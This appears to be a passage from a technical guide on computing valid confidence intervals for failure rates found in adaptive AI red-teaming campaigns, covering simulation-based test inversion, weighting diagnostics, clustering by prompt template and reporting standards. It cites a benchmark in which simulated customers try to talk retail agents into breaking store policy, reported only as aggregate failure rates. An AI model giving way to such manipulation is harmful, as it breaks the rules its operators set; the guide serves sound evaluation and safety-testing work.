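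An interval can pass a simulation check at some true rates and fail at others. A medical trial in Boston compared ECMO, a heart-lung machine for newborns, with conventional treatment, assigning babies at random at first and later giving all of them ECMO. Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, simulated this design 100,000 times at each of four pairs of survival rates and checked the lower limit of a standard likelihood-based interval. For a two-sided 95% interval, that limit should lie below the true difference in about 97.5% of runs. It did so in 100% of runs when the survival rates were 90% and 10%, 89.4% when they were 80% and 20%, and 97.2% when they were 70% and 30%. Testing only the 90% and 10% pair, or only the 70% and 30% pair, would have missed the shortfall at 80% and 20%.

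Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, had earlier found that the same kind of interval performed well under a different rule, randomised play-the-winner, in moderate-sized trials. That rule draws each treatment from an urn and adds a ball for the same treatment after a success, or for the other treatment after a failure. A coverage result for one selection rule is therefore weak evidence about coverage under another.

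A simulation can test an interval only against problems that the tester has built into the simulation. If every simulated probe from a family has the same failure rate, the results cannot show how the interval performs when the attacker learns, the judge makes mistakes or prompts share a template. The tester can add each of these to the simulation, but has to guess how large its effect is.

### Inverting simulated tests

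When an ordinary interval fails the check, the same simulations can produce a valid one. Bibaut and Kallus describe a general procedure for binary outcomes, following Wei and colleagues. A two-sided version for the failure rate of family 1 has four steps:

1. Pick a candidate set of failure rates, one for each family.
2. Simulate the whole campaign many times at those rates, and record family 1's observed rate each time.
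3. Keep the candidate set if family 1's observed rate in the real campaign falls within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.
4. Repeat over a grid of candidate sets. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest rate for family 1 among the sets that remain.

If a candidate set matches the true rates, the real campaign is one more draw from the simulated distribution, so step 3 discards that set at most about 5% of the time. This argument requires no normal approximation and works for any selection or stopping rule the tester can simulate.

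With one family, the calculation may not need a computer. Suppose a tester stops at the first failure, which arrives on probe 10. At a failure rate p, the chance of stopping by probe 10 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and the chance of reaching probe 10 is (1 − p)⁹. Setting each to 0.025 gives limits of 0.25% and 33.6%. If the true rate is 5%, intervals calculated this way contain it 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Wald interval.

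In the Boston trial, 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment, a difference of 37 percentage points. The likelihood-based method gave a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 13 points. Lin and Wei inverted tests under the actual design and obtained a limit of 3.5 points, which only just rules out a difference of zero.

The number of simulated campaigns needed grows exponentially with the number of families. With 100 candidate rates per family and 200 campaigns per combination of rates, three families require 200 million campaigns and seven require 2 × 10¹⁶.

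### Cheaper versions

Rosenberger and Hu's plug-in version avoids the grid by simulating only at the estimated rates, but it can fail when families have equal rates. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) measured the error in a design that samples two arms for half the budget and then uses only the arm that did better. They tested each hypothesised value for one arm and plugged in the observed mean of the other. The tests rejected true values up to 12 percentage points more often than intended. The simulation would still have the wrong distribution if the other arm's mean came from a separate sample as large as the whole experiment.

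Their remedy is to simulate with rates for the other families that are deliberately too high. A rule that chases failures then sends fewer probes to the family of interest, which spreads out its simulated results and makes the test more cautious. Cho and colleagues add

log log N_k / √N_k

to each other family's observed rate. The tester then has to vary only the rate of interest, so 100 candidate values and 200 campaigns each require 20,000 campaigns in total, however many families there are.

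The method was tested on three binary arms with success rates between 45% and 55%. Its coverage was similar to adaptive weighting's, and its intervals for the worst arm were up to 50% narrower than the next best method's. Each setting had only 200 runs, so a coverage estimate near the nominal 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Red-teamers should be careful with this correction when failures are rare or very common. For a family with 100 probes, it adds 15 percentage points, so the simulation would use 17% for an observed rate of 2%, and a rate of 90% would exceed 100%. The proof covers two-armed explore-then-commit designs, UCB, and rules that explore uniformly for a fixed share of probes and otherwise almost always choose a unique best arm. It does not cover Thompson sampling with tied families.

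For batched tests, *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits* (Hirano and Porter, 2023) replaces the individual probes with one normal draw per family in each batch. This replacement holds in the limit where the number of batches stays fixed and the batch size n grows while the gaps between families shrink like 1/√n, so that no amount of data makes the better family obvious. The variance of each draw depends on the family's share of that batch, which the earlier batches determine.

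With two families, two batches of n probes and Thompson sampling, a tester can check a hypothesised gap Δ by simulation. The tester first draws an observed rate for each family in batch 1, using normal errors and true rates that differ by Δ. Dividing the difference between the observed rates by its standard error gives z, and family 1 gets a share Φ(z) of batch 2. The tester then draws the batch 2 rates, with standard errors that match those shares, and pools the batches. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the pooled difference for that Δ. The interval contains every Δ for which the pooled difference observed in the real test is not in the outer 5% of this distribution.

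This avoids the plug-in problem because the hypothesis specifies the gap. The remaining unknown is the standard deviation of an outcome, which can be estimated well from large batches. A third family would bring the problem back because the hypothesis does not specify its gap from the other two. Bibaut and Kallus argue that weighting the data to force a normal distribution discards information, so a test calibrated to the actual distribution could detect smaller gaps. When failures are rare, the tester should simulate binary outcomes instead of normal draws.

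Simulation can also estimate how many failures a selection rule finds on average. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru, 2026) fits a simulator to logged data, runs a selection rule inside it and builds an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the fitted parameters. In red-teaming, this method would estimate the pooled failure rate averaged over repeated campaigns. The rule can be a black box, and the logged data can come from a different rule.

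None of these methods works for a human tester. Each one requires knowing which probe the tester would choose next in thousands of simulated histories, and a person can't redo a campaign 10,000 times without remembering earlier runs. A language-model attacker can start each run afresh, but it chooses probes by reading the target's replies, so a simulated pass or fail (0 or 1) doesn't give it enough input. Running it against the real target would provide those replies, but would mean repeating the campaign.

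### Diagnostics for a finished log

If the log contains selection probabilities, a few quick calculations show whether a weighted estimate depends on too few probes. Suppose a test has 200 rounds. One family's selection probability is 0.9 in half of them and 0.1 in the other half, and the tester draws it 90 times and 10 times respectively. Inverse probability weighting gives the 90 probes a weight of 1.11 each and the other 10 a weight of 10 each. The effective sample size is

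n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = (100 + 100)² / (111 + 1,000) = 36

For an estimate that divides by the total weight, these 100 probes are as informative as 36 equally weighted ones (n_eff ≈ 36). The ten rare probes have the smallest selection probability, 0.1, and therefore the largest weights. Each carries 5% of the total, so changing the outcome of one moves the estimate by five percentage points. If one of the ten had been selected with probability 0.01 instead, n_eff would fall below 8.

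With square-root weighting, each outcome's weight is 1/√e_t instead of 1/e_t, and n_eff rises to 80. A low n_eff shows that a few probes dominate the estimate, but a high n_eff does not show that the interval is valid. An unweighted average, for example, would have an n_eff of 100 despite its bias.

The weights also provide a check on the log, because the inverse probability weights of a family's probes should add up to about the number of rounds if the recorded probabilities are correct. Here they add up to exactly 200, and the standard deviation of that sum is √(100 × 0.11 + 100 × 9), or 30. A total of 350 would suggest that the software recorded different probabilities from the ones it used.

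### Clustered prompts

Testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur gives the standard correction, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes that share a template. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 526 independent ones. With m = 25 it is 3.4, and they are worth about 294.

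Corrections for adaptive selection do not remove the problem of clustering by template. They assume that once a probe's family is known, earlier responses don't help predict its outcome. When a tester reuses a template that has just worked, earlier responses help a great deal in predicting the outcome, so the assumption fails. Drawing each probe's template at random, with replacement, from a fixed bank restores the assumption, but the result then describes only the templates in that bank. A claim about templates that nobody has written yet still has to allow for clustering.

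Adaptive allocation can also increase the design effect by making cluster sizes unequal. When sizes differ, Σm²/Σm replaces m in the design effect formula. If ten templates supply ten probes each, the design effect at ρ = 0.1 is 1.9. If one productive template supplies 55 and the others five each, it is about 4.2. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the outcomes helped determine the cluster sizes.

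Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, show how large the effect can be. Their simulated customers try to talk a retail agent into breaking store policy and adapt to its replies. The basic version has 17 scenarios, each with nine instances that differ in details such as names and order numbers. Treating the 153 instances as independent gives a half-width of 7 to 8 percentage points for one agent's failure rate, while a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios gives about 18. Squaring the ratio of these half-widths gives a design effect of nearly 6, so the 153 conversations estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 26 independent ones would.

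Averaged over six agents, the failure rate was 0% in two scenarios and above 90% in two others. Accounting for clustering by scenario also changes one of the paper's comparisons. The benchmark's attacks raised the average failure rate by 14.1 points over the strongest older attack tested, but the scenario-level interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 29.2 points, which includes zero.

The 18 points describe how much the result might change with another 17 scenarios of the same kind. Repeating the same scenarios would not have revealed this uncertainty. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran a subset three times on two agents, the failure rates had standard deviations of only 1.7 and 0.6 points, which describe how reproducible the test is on its own scenarios.

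Kaur warns against putting n_eff into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In that model, each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. Suppose an AI has an average failure rate of 1%, and a tester sends ten prompts from each of 30 templates with ρ = 0.1. The chance of no failures is 4.9% if the prompts are independent and 12% under the beta-binomial model. Replacing the 300 prompts with n_eff = 158 independent ones gives 20%, which overcorrects. To bring the chance below 5% under the beta-binomial model, the tester needs 43 templates, or 430 prompts.

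### Choosing a method from the record

What the tester recorded limits both the method and the claim.

| What the tester has | Usable method | Claim the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule as runnable code, with families and outcomes | Test inversion, or an ordinary interval that passes a coverage simulation | Failure rate of each family |
| Every family's selection probability in every round | Adaptive weighting | Failure rate of a family or a stated mixture |
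| Batches with constant selection probabilities inside each | Batched least squares | Difference between two families |
| Families in order, with a guaranteed minimum number of probes | Debiasing, for example with ALEE | Failure rate of a family |
| Number of probes and failures per family | Confidence sequence | Failure rate of each family, whenever testing stopped |
| Free-form transcript with every probe scored | Hoeffding's bound | Average failure probability over the probes sent |
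| Results of several fresh campaigns | Clopper-Pearson interval on campaigns | Chance that another such campaign succeeds |

Each method still needs the conditions described earlier, such as fixed failure rates or enough failures for a normal approximation. Several rows often apply to the same log. The tester should choose one before seeing the results, because computing every interval and reporting the narrowest would lower its coverage.

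### What to report

Readers of published evaluations can rarely check an interval or compute their own. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a binary harm rate. None of the nine reported how dependent the trials were on each other.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety. It covers the trial unit, the exact counts, the clustering and the claim the result supports. It has no separate fields for how testers chose their probes or when they stopped, which readers of an adaptive evaluation also need. The table below combines the template's main statistical fields with these additions.

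| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target rate | The kind of failure, the scoring rule, and the family, mixture or set of probes that the rate describes |
| Trial unit | Prompt, response or campaign |
| Counts | Exact failures and trials in that unit for every family, including abandoned ones |
| Selection | The rule and its settings, with the smallest selection probability, or the fact that people chose freely |
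| Stopping | A total fixed in advance, or the condition that ended the test |
| Dependence | Number of templates, prompts per template and estimated ρ |
| Interval | Method, confidence level, one-sided or two-sided, and the lowest coverage in simulation |
| Judge | Error rates measured against human labels |
| Changes during the test | Updates to the model, the judge or the attacker |
| Exclusions | Number of discarded probes and the reasons |

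The effect of exclusions is easy to bound. Hashemi Rad and colleagues discarded 8 of 918 basic conversations, all involving two of the six agents. The average failure rate is 39.0% if all eight count as safe and 39.9% if all eight count as failures, so the exclusions hardly affect it.

Kaur's template also asks how strong the evidence has to be. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is worthwhile only if the evidence multiplies those odds by at most

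τ = 1/(L·O₀)

If L is 100 and the odds that the model is unsafe are even, a clean result has to cut those odds 100-fold. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the developer needs 915 independent prompts without a failure, or 458 for a tenfold cut. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the 100-fold cut takes 9,204 prompts. For an adaptive campaign, the same calculation applies to whole campaigns instead of prompts.

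A short statement can be enough when the record supports only a narrow claim. For the earlier example of 100 failures in 1,000 improvised probes, a developer could write: "Our testers sent 1,000 prompts of their own choosing, a number we fixed in advance, and human graders marked 100 responses as failures. With 95% confidence, the average failure probability of those prompts was between 5.7% and 14.3%. This range does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use."
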